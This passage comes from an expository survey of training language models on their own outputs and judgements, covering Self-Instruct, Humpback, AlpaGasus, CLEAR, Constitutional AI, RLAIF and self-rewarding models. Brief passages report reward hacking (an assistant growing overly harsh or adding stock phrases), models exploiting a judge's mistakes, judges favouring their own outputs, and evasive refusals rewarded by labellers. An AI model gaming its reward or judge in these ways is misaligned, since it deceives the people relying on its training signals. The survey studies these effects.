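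More than 90% of the re-examinations confirmed the earlier answer, right or wrong, and usually fewer than 2% corrected a wrong one. The text after the first answer used 17% to 48% of the tokens and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 points. This is a modest gain for the extra tokens, but it improves on the accuracy losses of 2023.

Other papers also find little correction after the first answer. In *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025), DeepSeek-R1 fixed only five wrong answers by checking them afterwards, and all five changes were to the formatting. Another reasoning model, QwQ, fixed none and changed three right answers to wrong ones. Models may do more useful checking while working towards their first answer. *FoE* (2026) reports that 67.1% of the corrections models attempted during their first solution were genuine, while fake corrections and refusals to correct were more common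 in later solutions. Kang and colleagues' method would miss any mistake that a model caught before reaching its first answer.

Kang and colleagues also tested whether these long re-examinations make good training data. They had Qwen3-8B write solutions, removed the wrong ones using an answer key, and made versions of the rest that stopped after the first statement of the answer, the second, and so on up to the sixth. They then fine-tuned a Llama model and a Qwen2.5 model on each version, keeping the total amount of text the same.

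The longest version gave about 4 points more accuracy than the shortest, even though it covered only half as many problems. Nearly all of the gain came from better first answers, and only 0.3 points came from later corrections. The researchers suggest that re-examinations show the model several routes to the same answer. If so, cutting them as padding would remove useful material.

Models can be trained to correct their own work. *Teaching Large Reasoning Models Effective Reflection* (2026) trained models on their own critiques and reports gains in accuracy and self-correction, though models with 1.5 billion parameters gained little. It used known answers to choose which critiques to keep. The results therefore suggest that an answer key can help a model learn to check its work, but they don't show that the model could have learned this without one.

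### How far self-training can go

Song and colleagues also ran the whole loop for several rounds on GSM8K, using Qwen-1.5 models with 7 to 72 billion weights that reasoned before giving a yes-or-no verdict. The gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, about as quickly for the largest model as for the smallest. When the 7-billion-weight model gave one-word verdicts instead, its gap was almost gone after the first round.

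The first example in this section suggests why. The judge removed the easily caught mistakes but kept 18 convincing wrong answers, and the model then trained on them. Next time, the model will write more answers like those, and the judge will probably accept them again.

The models became more likely to solve a problem on the first try, but less likely to solve it at least once in many tries. On some questions they had settled on a wrong answer and stopped producing the right one they had occasionally given before. This narrowing also happened when Qwen-1.5-72B judged the 7-billion-parameter model's answers, but not when the answers were checked against an answer key. Singh and colleagues also saw no such loss when they trained PaLM 2-L on solutions checked against known answers.

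Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, offer a theory of what self-training does. A model that trains only on its own outputs and judgements receives no new information about the world. It can still improve if it already contains good answers that it seldom produces. They call this sharpening, which means training the model to give the responses that it rates most highly:

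$$\hat\pi(x) \approx \arg\max_{y}\; r_{\text{self}}(y \mid x;\, \pi_{\text{base}})$$

Here $\pi_{\text{base}}$ is the original model, $\hat\pi$ is the trained one, and $r_{\text{self}}$ is the original model's rating of a response. The rating could be a verdict or a vote, but the theory uses the simplest choice, the probability the model gives the whole response.

A model that always takes the most likely next step can miss its most likely solution. Suppose it gives a 60% probability to starting with method A and 40% to starting with method B. Method A leads to ten equally likely solutions, each with an overall probability of 6%. Method B nearly always leads to the same solution, which has an overall probability of 36%, but the model misses it by starting with A. Finding the most likely solution can require an enormous search, while computing the probability of a given solution is easy.

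Huang, Block and colleagues tested this by sampling 50 responses per question, keeping the most probable one and fine-tuning the model on it. This raised the accuracy of Phi-3.5-mini, a small Microsoft model, by about 19% on MATH but only 2% on GSM8K, compared with the original model always choosing the most likely next token. These figures are somewhat optimistic, because the researchers chose combinations of model and task that had looked promising and reported the best point in each training run. Probability is also a crude rating because it favours short responses, which on GSM8K sometimes led GPT-3.5 to skip the reasoning.

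The theory also sets a limit. If $y^\star(x)$ is the model's most probable response to question $x$, then its coverage coefficient is

$$C_{\text{cov}} = \mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\frac{1}{\pi_{\text{base}}(y^\star(x) \mid x)}\right]$$

The coefficient is 20 if the model produces that response once in 20 attempts, and a million if it does so once in a million. In the worst case, the number of samples that self-training needs grows roughly in proportion to this coefficient, so a model can't learn much from a good response it almost never writes.

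The researchers also prove in the same paper that reinforcement learning can avoid the dependence on coverage if it explores unusual responses and the model has a suitable mathematical structure. In one simplified class of models, this exponentially reduces the number of samples needed. But the training still aims for the response that the original model ranks highest, so exploration finds that response faster without making it more correct.

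Some earlier results are harder to fit into this account. After training on majority answers, both PaLM (with voting) and the models of Zuo and colleagues beat the original model's majority vote, although some of Zuo and colleagues' gain came from finishing within the token limit. If self-training only taught a model to give its original majority answer to each question, neither gain should have been possible. The theory allows for training on one question to help with others, but then a model's original best guess on a question doesn't strictly limit how well it can do after training. In both cases, though, the model could solve a fair share of the problems before self-training.

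## Instruction data that a model writes and grades

Nearly all the tasks so far have had a right answer that an answer key, a program or a vote could identify, though not always reliably, but many everyday requests have no single right answer. In one experiment, GPT-3 wrote a letter from a pet to its owner, complaining that the owner had become less affectionate and had pushed it away on the couch. Such a letter has no correct version, and a vote among several attempts would be useless because no two would match.

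Researchers call the training data for such requests instruction data. Each example pairs an instruction, and sometimes an input such as a paragraph to summarise, with a suitable response. Researchers have tried having models write the instructions, the responses, or both, instead of hiring people to do it.

### How Self-Instruct works

In *Self-Instruct*, Wang, Kordi and colleagues (2022) had GPT-3 write instruction data and then fine-tuned the same model on it. They and their labmates first wrote 175 seed tasks, each with one instruction and one worked example.

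1. Write instructions. A few-shot prompt shows GPT-3 eight instructions from the pool, normally six human-written ones and two that it wrote earlier, and GPT-3 adds new ones.
2. Sort them. A second prompt asks GPT-3 whether each new task is a classification task, meaning one with only a few possible outputs, such as deciding whether a tweet is political.
3. Write examples. For most tasks, GPT-3 writes an input and then the output. For classification tasks, it picks the label first and then writes an input to fit. The usual order gave lopsided data here. In a task about spotting grammatical errors, for instance, GPT-3 usually wrote sentences without any.
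4. Filter. A new instruction joins the pool only if its word overlap (ROUGE-L) with every existing instruction is below 0.7. Other rules remove instructions that mention images or graphs, examples with the same input but different outputs, and outputs that merely repeat the input.
5. Train. GPT-3 learns to produce the output from the instruction and input.

This produced 52,445 instructions with 82,439 examples. The filter checks that each instruction is new and each example has a sensible form, but no step checks the quality of the responses.

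One of the researchers inspected 200 instructions, each with one example. The instruction described a valid task in 92% of cases and the input was appropriate in 79%, but the output was correct and acceptable in only 58%. All three parts were valid in 54% of cases, with a sampling error of about seven points either way.

Training on them still helped a lot. The table gives ROUGE-L scores on 119 unseen tasks from Super-NaturalInstructions, a collection of language tasks with human-written instructions.

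| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 6.8 |
| GPT-3, fine-tuned on the human-made data behind T0, an earlier model | 37.9 |
| GPT-3, fine-tuned on its own data | 39.9 |
| InstructGPT (text-davinci-001) | 40.8 |
| GPT-3, fine-tuned on other Super-NaturalInstructions tasks | 49.5 |
| GPT-3, fine-tuned on its own data and those tasks | 51.6 |

InstructGPT, OpenAI's instruction-following version of GPT-3, was trained with human-written examples and private user data. Human-made data in the same style as the test was clearly better than data GPT-3 generated, but adding GPT-3's data to it still raised the score by two points.

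The researchers also wrote a more practical set of 252 requests, about things like emails and social media, and rated the models' responses themselves. GPT-3 trained on its own data beat GPT-3 trained on either human-made collection by a large margin, and came within 5% of InstructGPT. The human-made collections were a poor match for this test because they mostly cover standard research tasks. The result would be more convincing if outside raters had judged the responses.

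### Why flawed examples still help

Before fine-tuning, GPT-3 scored only 6.8. It usually answered an instruction with irrelevant, repetitive text and didn't stop when it should have, so even an example with a wrong answer could teach it to respond to the request, in roughly the right form, and then stop. Wang and colleagues note that most of the flawed examples were partly correct or at least in the right format. On Super-NaturalInstructions, the gains levelled off after only a few hundred instructions, which suggests that GPT-3 was mostly learning something simple. On the practical requests, they levelled off at around 16,000 instructions.

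Varied mistakes also tend to cancel out. Suppose the training set contains many similar requests, and a share $q_k$ of the responses are of kind $k$. If the model gives each kind a probability $p_k$, the average fine-tuning loss is

$$L = -\sum_k q_k \log p_k$$

which is smallest when $p_k = q_k$. If 58% of the responses are good and the other 42% are bad in fourteen different ways, the model learns to give each kind of bad response a probability of 3%. Choosing the most likely kind then gives a good response every time. As with voting, this fails if the mistakes agree with one another.

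GPT-3 also generated these errors itself. If one of its examples contains a wrong date, the model was probably already likely to produce that date. Training on the example therefore does less new damage than training on an unfamiliar error would, but it doesn't correct the error.

The flaws still hurt performance. When the researchers had text-davinci-003, a newer and stronger InstructGPT model, rewrite all the outputs, GPT-3 trained on the new version did 10% better. This was distillation, so some of the gain may have come from the stronger model's better style as well as from fewer mistakes.

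### Writing instructions for human text

GPT-3 generated all of Self-Instruct's responses from its own weights. In *Self-Alignment with Instruction Backtranslation*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2023) instead took the responses from the web and had a model write only the instructions. For a passage about the Asscher, baguette and emerald cuts, the model wrote the instruction "List the most popular diamond cuts in the Art Deco era."

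In "Self-Alignment with Instruction Backtranslation", LLaMA was both the judge and the target model. The researchers started with 3,200 human-written pairs of instructions and responses from Open Assistant, a public dataset. They fine-tuned one copy of LLaMA to answer instructions and another to write an instruction for a given response. The second copy wrote instructions for about 502,000 web passages. The first copy then rated each pair on a five-point scale, and the researchers fine-tuned LLaMA on the seed examples and the best-rated pairs. The new model rated all the pairs again, and the 41,821 that scored at least 4.5 went into the training set for the final model, Humpback.

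Under the rating prompt, an incomplete or off-topic answer gets a low score, a helpful answer that reads like a blog post gets a 3, and an answer that looks as if an expert assistant wrote it for the request gets a 5. The scale mentions expert knowledge but has no explicit criterion for whether the answer is true.

To test the ratings, Li and colleagues fine-tuned the 7-billion-weight LLaMA on growing amounts of web data and had GPT-4 compare its responses with those of text-davinci-003. Adding more unselected pairs did not improve the model and sometimes made it worse. When the data included only pairs rated at least 4, or at least 4.5, the model kept improving as the data grew. The unselected pairs are in effect a random sample, so this is a fair comparison between selecting by rating and selecting at random.

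The ratings helped, although LLaMA was a poor judge. One researcher labelled 250 pairs by hand and rated 20% of them high quality. The table compares three judges on these pairs. The last column shows how often a small LLaMA model beat text-davinci-003 after training on 100 examples that each judge picked.

| Judge | Share of its picks that were good | Share of the good pairs it found | Win rate after training |
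|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA, trained on the seeds | 44% | 9% | 35.7% |
| LLaMA, after one round | 52% | 44% | 37.7% |
| GPT-4 | 88% | 92% | 41.0% |

By the odds formula from the previous section, the first judge multiplied the odds of a good pair by about 3, the second by about 4 and GPT-4 by about 29. The second judge's main advantage over the first was finding far more of the good pairs. It's hard to tell whether its picks were also better, because the first judge picked only about ten of the 250 pairs and the win rates have margins of error of about three points.

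The web text mainly added variety. On its own, the selected web data was no better than the same amount of seed data, but the two together were much better than the seeds alone. The seeds show how an assistant should answer, while the web passages cover many more subjects. Because the two differed in style, labeling them helped. Adding a sentence to each training example to mark its source, and using both sentences at test time, gave a win rate of 66.5%, compared with 60.0% without labels.

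The researchers also measured how quickly the win rate $w$ rose with the number of training examples $N$ by fitting

$$w = \alpha \log N + C$$

$\alpha$ was 6.95 for Humpback's data and 4.43 for Open Assistant's human-written data, so each doubling of the data raised the win rate about 1.6 times as much with Humpback's data. The 65-billion-weight Humpback beat text-davinci-003 on 83.7% of requests, while Guanaco, a LLaMA model of the same size trained on 9,000 Open Assistant examples, did so on 71.8%. In a separate test, human raters' preferences were broadly similar to GPT-4's.

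Most of the improvement was in areas where web text should help. Humpback succeeded on 41 of 251 test requests where the model trained only on the seeds had failed. Thirty of these asked for information or advice, and only three involved reasoning.

One of the paper's examples of better mathematical reasoning has a wrong answer. Jeff jogs twice around a three-mile course, taking 20 minutes and then 25, so his average speed is 8 miles per hour. The seed model counted only one lap and answered 4. Humpback counted both laps but got the units wrong and answered 13.33.

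Training also doesn't seem to have given Humpback much new general knowledge. With no examples in the prompt, the 65-billion-weight version scored 59.0% on MMLU, compared with 54.8% for the original LLaMA. But LLaMA scored 63.4% with five examples, so the training may mostly have made existing knowledge easier to use.

### Filtering data with a stronger judge

A model can also grade instruction data that already exists. Stanford's Alpaca dataset has 52,002 examples, with responses from text-davinci-003. In *AlpaGasus*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2023) had ChatGPT rate each response for accuracy from 0 to 5, then fine-tuned LLaMA models with 7 and 13 billion weights on the 9,229 examples that scored at least 4.5. This is not self-training, because different models wrote the data, graded it and learned from it.

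GPT-4 rated the resulting models, called AlpaGasus, above models trained on all of Alpaca and above those trained on 9,000 random examples. Three people also compared the larger AlpaGasus with the model trained on all of Alpaca. By majority vote, AlpaGasus won on 63 of 160 requests, tied on 64 and lost on 33.

The benefits were much smaller on tests with fixed answers. Selected examples beat random ones on all four tests at both model sizes, but always by less than two points. On HumanEval, which has 164 coding problems, the difference was about one problem. On MMLU, the full dataset beat the selected examples by about two points (40.9% against 38.8% for the smaller model). The ratings seem to have improved the style and relevance of the responses more than the models' knowledge or problem-solving.

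The filter also changed the mix of tasks. It removed 88% of the coding examples, compared with 82% of the whole dataset, so coding's share fell from 1.4% to 0.9%. AlpaGasus matched or beat the model trained on the full dataset on 22 of 29 skills, but coding was among the seven where it had no advantage. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the loss of coding data. Each rating may have been reasonable, but ChatGPT had no instruction to keep the mix of tasks balanced.

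### Filtering and correcting with the same model

*Automated Data Curation for Robust Language Model Fine-Tuning* (Chen and Mueller, 2024) presents CLEAR, a method in which the model being fine-tuned curates its own training data, without a stronger model as judge. Chen and Mueller tested it with GPT-3.5 Turbo and the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2.

They used three datasets with known answers: questions about Wikipedia passages (SQuAD), the DROP reading test, and emails to sort into seven themes. They deliberately spoiled 20% of the training responses, by swapping responses between emails or by replacing an answer with a random sentence from the passage. CLEAR then has two stages:

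1. Filter. The model writes several answers of its own and compares them with the response in the dataset. It also says how confident it is that the response is good. These two signals make up a confidence score, and the half of the data with the lowest scores is dropped from training.
2. Correct. The model fine-tuned on the remaining half writes new responses to the training prompts. The original model compares each with the old response, and where it is at least 80% confident that the new one is better, the corrected example goes into the training set. Fine-tuning then starts again.

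The table gives GPT-3.5 Turbo's accuracy on clean test questions after each kind of training.

| Training data | SQuAD | Emails | DROP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything, including the spoiled responses | 64.5 | 43.0 | 56.8 |
| A random half | 62.9 | 43.0 | 65.2 |
| The half with the best ratings out of 5 | 78.4 | 39.7 | 73.0 |
| The half with the highest confidence scores | 81.5 | 46.7 | 71.7 |
| The most confident half, plus corrections | 81.9 | 56.3 | 73.0 |

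At the same budget, selecting examples by rating clearly beat random selection on SQuAD and DROP but did worse on the emails. GPT-3.5 Turbo rated the examples on Humpback's five-point scale, which describes a helpful, well-written answer and is a strange way to judge whether an email has the right label. In one SQuAD example, the model gave a 4 to both a wrong answer and the right one.

Training on the random half raised accuracy on DROP by more than eight points, even though that half should contain about the same share of spoiled responses as the full dataset. Either training on less data helped for some other reason, or results vary a lot between runs, in which case differences of a few points in this table mean little. Llama-2 improved less evenly. Filtering raised its accuracy on SQuAD from 49.9% to 59.9% but lowered it on the emails from 50.7% to 49.7%.

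Correcting data was riskier than filtering it. Accuracy on the emails after training fell to 6.0% when the original GPT-3.5 Turbo, rather than the fine-tuned version, wrote the replacement responses. The fine-tuned version had learned how this dataset labels emails from the data that passed the filter. The original model had not, but as the judge it evidently rated many of its own responses above the correct ones.

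As in the basketball test, the researchers supplied the mistakes, which were probably easier to catch than the model's own.

### Ratings against simpler rules

AlpaGasus became known for beating a model trained on over five times as much data, but that result is weak evidence that the ratings helped. *Instruction Data Selection via Answer Divergence* (2026) compares two newer models fine-tuned on three full instruction datasets, of 52,000 to 100,000 examples, with the same models fine-tuned on 10,000 random examples from each. Averaged over five runs, one model did better with the random examples on all three datasets, by 0.7 to 2.7 points, and the other did worse, by 1.1 to 1.6 points. A small set can therefore beat a large one without any judgement of quality, so a rating method should at least beat a random set of the same size.

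Another simple rule is to select examples by length. *Long Is More for Alignment* (2024) trained a model on the 1,000 Alpaca examples with the longest responses. Judges consistently preferred it to a model trained on LIMA, a set of 1,000 examples that people had chosen by hand. As a judge, GPT-4 may favour long answers, but the two models wrote answers of similar length, so this bias probably doesn't explain the result.

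In *Rethinking Data Selection*, Pandia, Misra and Ettinger (2026) compared random selection with five scores meant to find difficult examples, such as those where the model assigns a low probability to the response. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B and OLMo 2 7B on between 1% and 75% of three multiple-choice datasets. Random selection often did as well as the difficulty scores or better. This is indirect evidence about written ratings, because the scores come from the model's internal calculations.

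Their explanation is coverage. They sorted the training examples into clusters of similar ones and compared $P$, the share of the full dataset in each cluster, with $Q$, the share of the selected examples. The difference between them is the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

$$\text{JSD}(P, Q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_j P_j \log\frac{P_j}{M_j} + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_j Q_j \log\frac{Q_j}{M_j}, \qquad M_j = \tfrac{1}{2}(P_j + Q_j)$$

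This divergence is zero when the selection has the same mix as the full dataset and grows as the two mixes move apart. Random selection always had the lowest divergence. Across methods and budgets, higher divergence went with lower accuracy, with correlations between −0.71 and −0.90. However, smaller selections may have both higher divergence and lower accuracy just because they are small, and Pandia and colleagues acknowledge they have not shown that coverage causes the difference.

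They then tried selecting for coverage directly, by taking one example from each of many clusters. On the multiple-choice datasets, this did about as well as random selection. They also tested it on 50,000 examples from Tülu 3, a much more varied instruction dataset. Trained on a quarter of these chosen for coverage, OLMo 2 scored 40.2% on HumanEval, compared with 37.5% for random selection and at most 32.3% for the difficulty scores. With only 5% of the examples, random selection did better than coverage (36.5% against 31.8%). All of these scores were below the 45.9% from training on all 50,000.

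Ratings can cause the same problem, as the loss of coding examples from Alpaca shows. One remedy is to choose only part of the data by score and the rest at random. *Train on Validation (ToV)* (2025), which also uses calculated scores, compared an even mix of top-scoring and random examples with top-scoring examples alone. The mix did better in three of five instruction-tuning experiments. *LASER* (2025) instead sorts instructions into seven types before scoring them. It points out that quality scores often ignore whether maths or coding solutions are correct.

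How much a rating can help also depends on how bad the data is initially. If a judge multiplies the odds of a good example by 3, the share of good examples rises from 20% to 43% in a pool like Humpback's web data, but only from 90% to 96% in a pool that is already clean. In the clean pool, removing a few bad examples may not make up for losing most of the examples of some useful skill.

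## AI labels compared with human labels

A model that rates training examples does a job that people used to do. In April 2023, Pope judged that models already matched people at many such tasks, but offered no measurements. Gilardi, Alizadeh and Kubli (2023) provided some that spring in *ChatGPT Outperforms Crowd-Workers for Text-Annotation Tasks*.

### Labelling tweets

The researchers had 6,183 tweets and news articles, most of them about content moderation, the screening of social media posts. Political science students had labelled whether a text was relevant, which of six topics it covered, whether it supported keeping or repealing Section 230, a US internet law, and whether it described content moderation as a problem or a solution.

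ChatGPT (then running GPT-3.5 Turbo) and crowd workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk received the same instructions. On average, ChatGPT matched the students' labels about 25 percentage points more often than the crowd workers did. Each ChatGPT label cost less than a third of a cent, about one-thirtieth as much as a crowd worker's.

This is good evidence that a model could beat crowd workers at imitating trained annotators. It can't show how ChatGPT compares with the students, because their labels were the standard. The researchers also measured accuracy only on texts where two students agreed, which probably excluded many of the hardest ones. Even on the remaining texts, ChatGPT's accuracy on the yes-or-no question of relevance ranged from 59% to 83% across the four sets.

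ChatGPT was more consistent than the human annotators. Two runs at the default temperature gave the same label 91% of the time, compared with 79% for two students and 56% for two crowd workers. As with majority voting, though, agreement is weak evidence of accuracy.

### When a model can replace an annotator

An accuracy of 70% may be poor on one task and as good as anyone manages on another, because people disagree too. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, therefore compare the model with individual people. Their test has four steps:

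1. Label. At least three people and the model label the same items, usually 50 to 100 of them.
2. Leave one person out. For each item, the test checks whether the model or the missing person agrees better with everyone else.
3. Count. For person $j$, $\rho_j^f$ is the share of items on which the model does at least as well as that person, and $\rho_j^h$ is the share on which the person does at least as well as the model. Ties count for both.
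4. Decide. The model beats person $j$ if $\rho_j^f > \rho_j^h - \varepsilon$ by a statistically significant margin. It passes if it beats at least half of the people.

The allowance $\varepsilon$ reflects the lower cost of a model. It is 0.1 for comparisons with crowd workers and 0.2 for comparisons with experts. If an expert does at least as well as the model on 85% of items, the model needs to do at least as well as the expert on just over 65%. A model that passes is therefore good enough given its lower cost, but it may still be worse than the expert.

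Calderon and colleagues tried six models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, on ten datasets. With no examples in the prompt, at least one model passed on every dataset except SummEval, which asks for ratings of summaries, and MT-Bench, which asks which of two chatbot conversations is better. With four worked examples in the prompt, two models passed on SummEval. Asking for a chain of thought lowered performance in 45% of cases. On skin lesions, all the models that could read images passed when judging colours but struggled with shape, such as whether a lesion was symmetrical.

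MT-Bench matters most for data curation because developers usually collect preferences as choices between two responses. It has only 120 items, though, so the test may have been too weak to detect a model that was about as good as the experts.

A newer version of the test covers more datasets and stronger models. Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *AltRA-Test*, draw three human labels for each item, swap one for the model's label, and measure how agreement changes. On their scale, 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. If $R_h$ is the agreement among the three people and $R_m$ is the agreement after the swap, the model passes when the data clearly support

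$$R_m > R_h - 0.1\,(1 - R_h)$$

For example, if human agreement is 0.60, agreement after the swap has to stay above 0.56. The table shows results for two models that reasoned before labelling.

| Dataset | Three people | Two people and Gemini 3.1 Pro | Two people and GPT-5.6 Terra |
|---|---|---|---|
| CEBaB (sentiment of restaurant reviews) | 0.72 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| SummEval (quality of summaries) | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.54 |
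| 10k-Prompts (quality of prompts) | 0.37 | 0.40 | 0.35 |
| MultiPref (preferences between responses) | 0.28 | 0.33 | 0.24 |
| Persuasion (a text-labelling task) | 0.31 | 0.06 | 0.15 |
| Loneliness (a text-labelling task) | 0.90 | 0.57 | 0.38 |

In 201 pairings of 18 models with 20 datasets, models that reasoned first passed 35.3% of the time. Choosing the best prompting method for each pairing raised this to 47.3%, but that figure overstates the models' performance because every extra attempt is another chance to pass by luck. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed with at least one method on 16 of 20 datasets, and GPT-5.6 Terra on 8 of 17.

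Pope's "many" seems right for the best current models, but how "simple" a task is for people is a poor guide to whether models can do it. People found it easy to agree on the Loneliness labels, but every model failed at that task.

A pass also means little when people hardly agree. In simulations, a model that answered at random could pass once human agreement fell below 0.1. Agreement was below 0.2 on most of the datasets where people compared generated outputs. On such tasks, a model may match the average annotator because neither provides much information.

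### Small errors that all point the same way

Even very accurate labels can lead to a false conclusion. Suppose a researcher has 2,000 sentences from each of two parties' manifestos, and 30% of each party's sentences express right-wing economic views. A model labels the second party's sentences perfectly but wrongly marks 5% of the first party's 1,400 other sentences as right-wing. The labels are 98% accurate overall, but the measured share of right-wing sentences is 33.5% for the first party and 30% for the second, and a standard test would show a significant difference that doesn't exist.

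Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, measured how often models' labels lead to different conclusions than human labels. They had 18 models label texts for 37 tasks from published social science, then tested 2,361 hypotheses with the human labels and with the models' labels. Labels from the best models, such as GPT-4o, led to a different conclusion about 31% of the time, as an average of the error rates for real and absent effects. Labels from the smallest models did so about half the time. On one task, some labels had a weighted F1 score (a measure of accuracy) of 93% but still led to the wrong conclusion for half the hypotheses.

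These figures partly reflect how demanding the comparison is. A result that falls just short of significance with human labels needs only a slight change to become significant, and errors were most common near that threshold. But Baumann and colleagues also found errors when effects were strong, and on several tasks the models' labels did more damage than equally frequent random mistakes would have.

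Mistakes in training data tend to cancel out when they vary, but not when they are consistent. Ten crowd workers make different mistakes, whereas a single model repeats the same ones across the whole dataset. Its labels can therefore be more accurate than any one worker's and still train the target model to make a mistake that would have averaged out across the workers' labels.

### Constitutional AI

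Developers also use labels to train assistants on preferences. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare two responses, $y_1$ and $y_2$, to the same prompt $x$. A second network, called a preference model, learns to give each response a score $r$ that predicts their choices. The usual formula is

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2))}}$$

so a response that scores one point higher should win about 73% of the time. The assistant then trains by reinforcement learning with $r$ as its reward. This typically requires tens of thousands of human comparisons.

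Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, replaced the human comparisons about harm with a model's. People still provided 135,296 comparisons about helpfulness. The method first improves responses by rewriting them and then compares pairs of responses:

1. Respond. A model that has learned only to be helpful receives a prompt meant to provoke a harmful answer. Asked for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi, it recommends an app.
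2. Criticise. The same model identifies what is wrong with its response, in this case that hacking invades the neighbour's privacy and may be illegal.
3. Revise. The model rewrites the response and now advises against the idea. Steps 2 and 3 run four times, each time with one of 16 written principles picked at random.
4. Fine-tune. A pre-trained model learns to give the revised responses, along with ordinary helpful ones.
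5. Compare. The fine-tuned model writes two responses to each provoking prompt. A separate language model reads them with one of 16 principles for choosing between responses, such as preferring what a wise and polite person would say. The probability it gives to each option becomes the label.
6. Reinforce. A preference model learns from these labels and the human ones about helpfulness, and supplies the reward for reinforcement learning.

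Few-shot prompting produced 140,335 of the 182,831 prompts meant to provoke harmful responses, and people wrote the rest. The model sometimes wrote a critique when it should have written a revision, or the reverse, so its prompt also included examples of each. No filter checked the revisions before training.

The critiques were often inaccurate or overstated, but the revisions were generally less harmful than the original responses. The largest models revised about as well without writing a critique first. This suggests that most of the benefit came from the instruction to remove harmful content, and that fine-tuning trained the model to act as if it had been given that instruction, much as context distillation does.

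Crowd workers then chatted with the finished models and chose between their responses. At a given level of helpfulness, the model trained on AI comparisons was less harmful than the one trained on human comparisons. This is weaker evidence for AI labels than it would be if the human labels and the final test had used the same criterion. The people who made the original comparisons picked the less harmful response, which probably rewarded evasive answers such as "I can't answer that". The crowd workers in the final test had instructions to prefer a response that explained its objection.

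The result is better evidence that AI labels are easier to update. When developers change their minds about what they want, they can rewrite the principles and generate new labels, whereas they would have to collect human labels again.

In a test on 438 pairs of responses, language models came close to preference models trained on several hundred thousand human labels. The trend suggested that models with more than 52 billion weights would match them. Reasoning before each choice made the larger models more accurate but pushed their probabilities close to 0% or 100%. Bai and colleagues limited the probabilities to between 40% and 60%, because otherwise the assistant learned to give more extreme responses.

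Training for too long also caused reward hacking. The assistant became overly harsh, or added stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most of its responses to provoking prompts.

### AI feedback against human feedback

Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) compared AI and human labels more directly in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), a model chooses the better response instead of a person, and the rest of the training stays the same. They report performance comparable to human feedback on summarisation, helpful dialogue and harmless dialogue.

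The researchers also tried using a labeller no larger than the model being trained, and even the same model. Reinforcement learning still improved on the fine-tuned starting model. This is evidence that a model's own preferences can carry useful information, and that there was a generation-verification gap to exploit. It doesn't show that those preferences were as good as people's, because the comparison was with the starting model, not one trained on human feedback.

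Lee and colleagues then dropped the preference model and had the labelling model score responses directly during training. This worked better than the usual RLAIF. A preference model only approximates the labeller's judgements, so dropping it may have removed a source of error.

A 2026 statistical review, also titled *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the method as replacing the probability that a person prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ with the probability that a model does. It reaches a similar conclusion about summarisation and dialogue, but leaves open how the model's biases affect what the assistant learns. For example, if the model consistently prefers longer responses, the assistant could learn to write longer ones, even if the model made many comparisons.

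### A model that trains on its own judgements

In RLAIF, the judge normally stays the same throughout training. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) argue that this limits progress because a fixed judge can't improve as the assistant does. They also argue that relying on human preferences may limit training to a human level. They used one model, Llama 2 70B, as both assistant and judge.

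The model writes several responses to each prompt, then scores them by following a written judging prompt. The scores determine a better response $y^+$ and a worse one $y^-$. The model trains on these pairs by direct preference optimisation (DPO), which needs no separate preference model. DPO minimises

$$L(\theta) = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \left[\log \frac{\pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+ \mid x)} - \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y^- \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^- \mid x)}\right]\right)$$

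where $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a fixed reference copy, $\beta$ is a constant, and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. The loss falls as the model becomes more likely to write $y^+$ and less likely to write $y^-$, relative to the reference copy. The updated model then writes and judges the next set of responses.

Only the order of the two responses matters here, so even if both are poor, training still makes the model more likely to write the one it ranked higher.

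Yuan and colleagues report that both the responses and the judgements improved during training. After three rounds, their Llama 2 model beat Claude 2, Gemini Pro and a 2023 version of GPT-4 on AlpacaEval 2.0. That test uses another model to choose the better response to a general request, so the result shows that Llama 2 had learned to write responses that a model judge tends to choose. It is weak evidence that Llama 2 had overtaken GPT-4 in knowledge or reasoning.

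*Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) says that existing self-rewarding methods do poorly in maths, and proposes judging each step of a solution instead of the whole response. The poor results would be expected if the judge misses the same errors that the writer makes. The paper also notes that researchers had rarely studied model judgements of individual steps in maths.

The other weak point is that the method trains the model to answer but does little to train it to judge. Improvements in judging are largely a side effect of better answering, and may run out. According to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), the judge stops improving, its feedback stops adding information, and the model starts to exploit the judge's mistakes. A follow-up method, Meta-Rewarding, adds a third role in which the model grades its own judgements and trains on those grades. It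 also corrects for judges' bias toward long responses. But the same model still fills all three roles, so the risk of shared errors remains.

*Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) gives mathematical guarantees for a related procedure, a form of sharpening in which the reward is the log-probability that the current model assigns to a response, $\log \pi_{\theta_t}(y \mid x)$. The guarantees don't directly cover a model that follows a judging prompt, as Llama 2 did.

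### Judges that favour their own writing

A common objection to AI labels is that models prefer their own work. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024) distinguishes self-preference, which is rating one's own outputs above those of people or other models, from self-recognition, which is the ability to identify one's own outputs. Neither requires the other; for example, a model could favour its own text because its ratings favour a certain style, without identifying the author.

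*Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) argues that a good model often should prefer its own answers because they are better. Where one response was objectively better, much of the self-preference in capable models was legitimate. Harmful self-preference persisted mainly on questions the judge had answered badly. Stronger models gave fewer bad answers, but when they did, they more strongly preferred their own. Writing a long chain of thought before judging reduced this bias.

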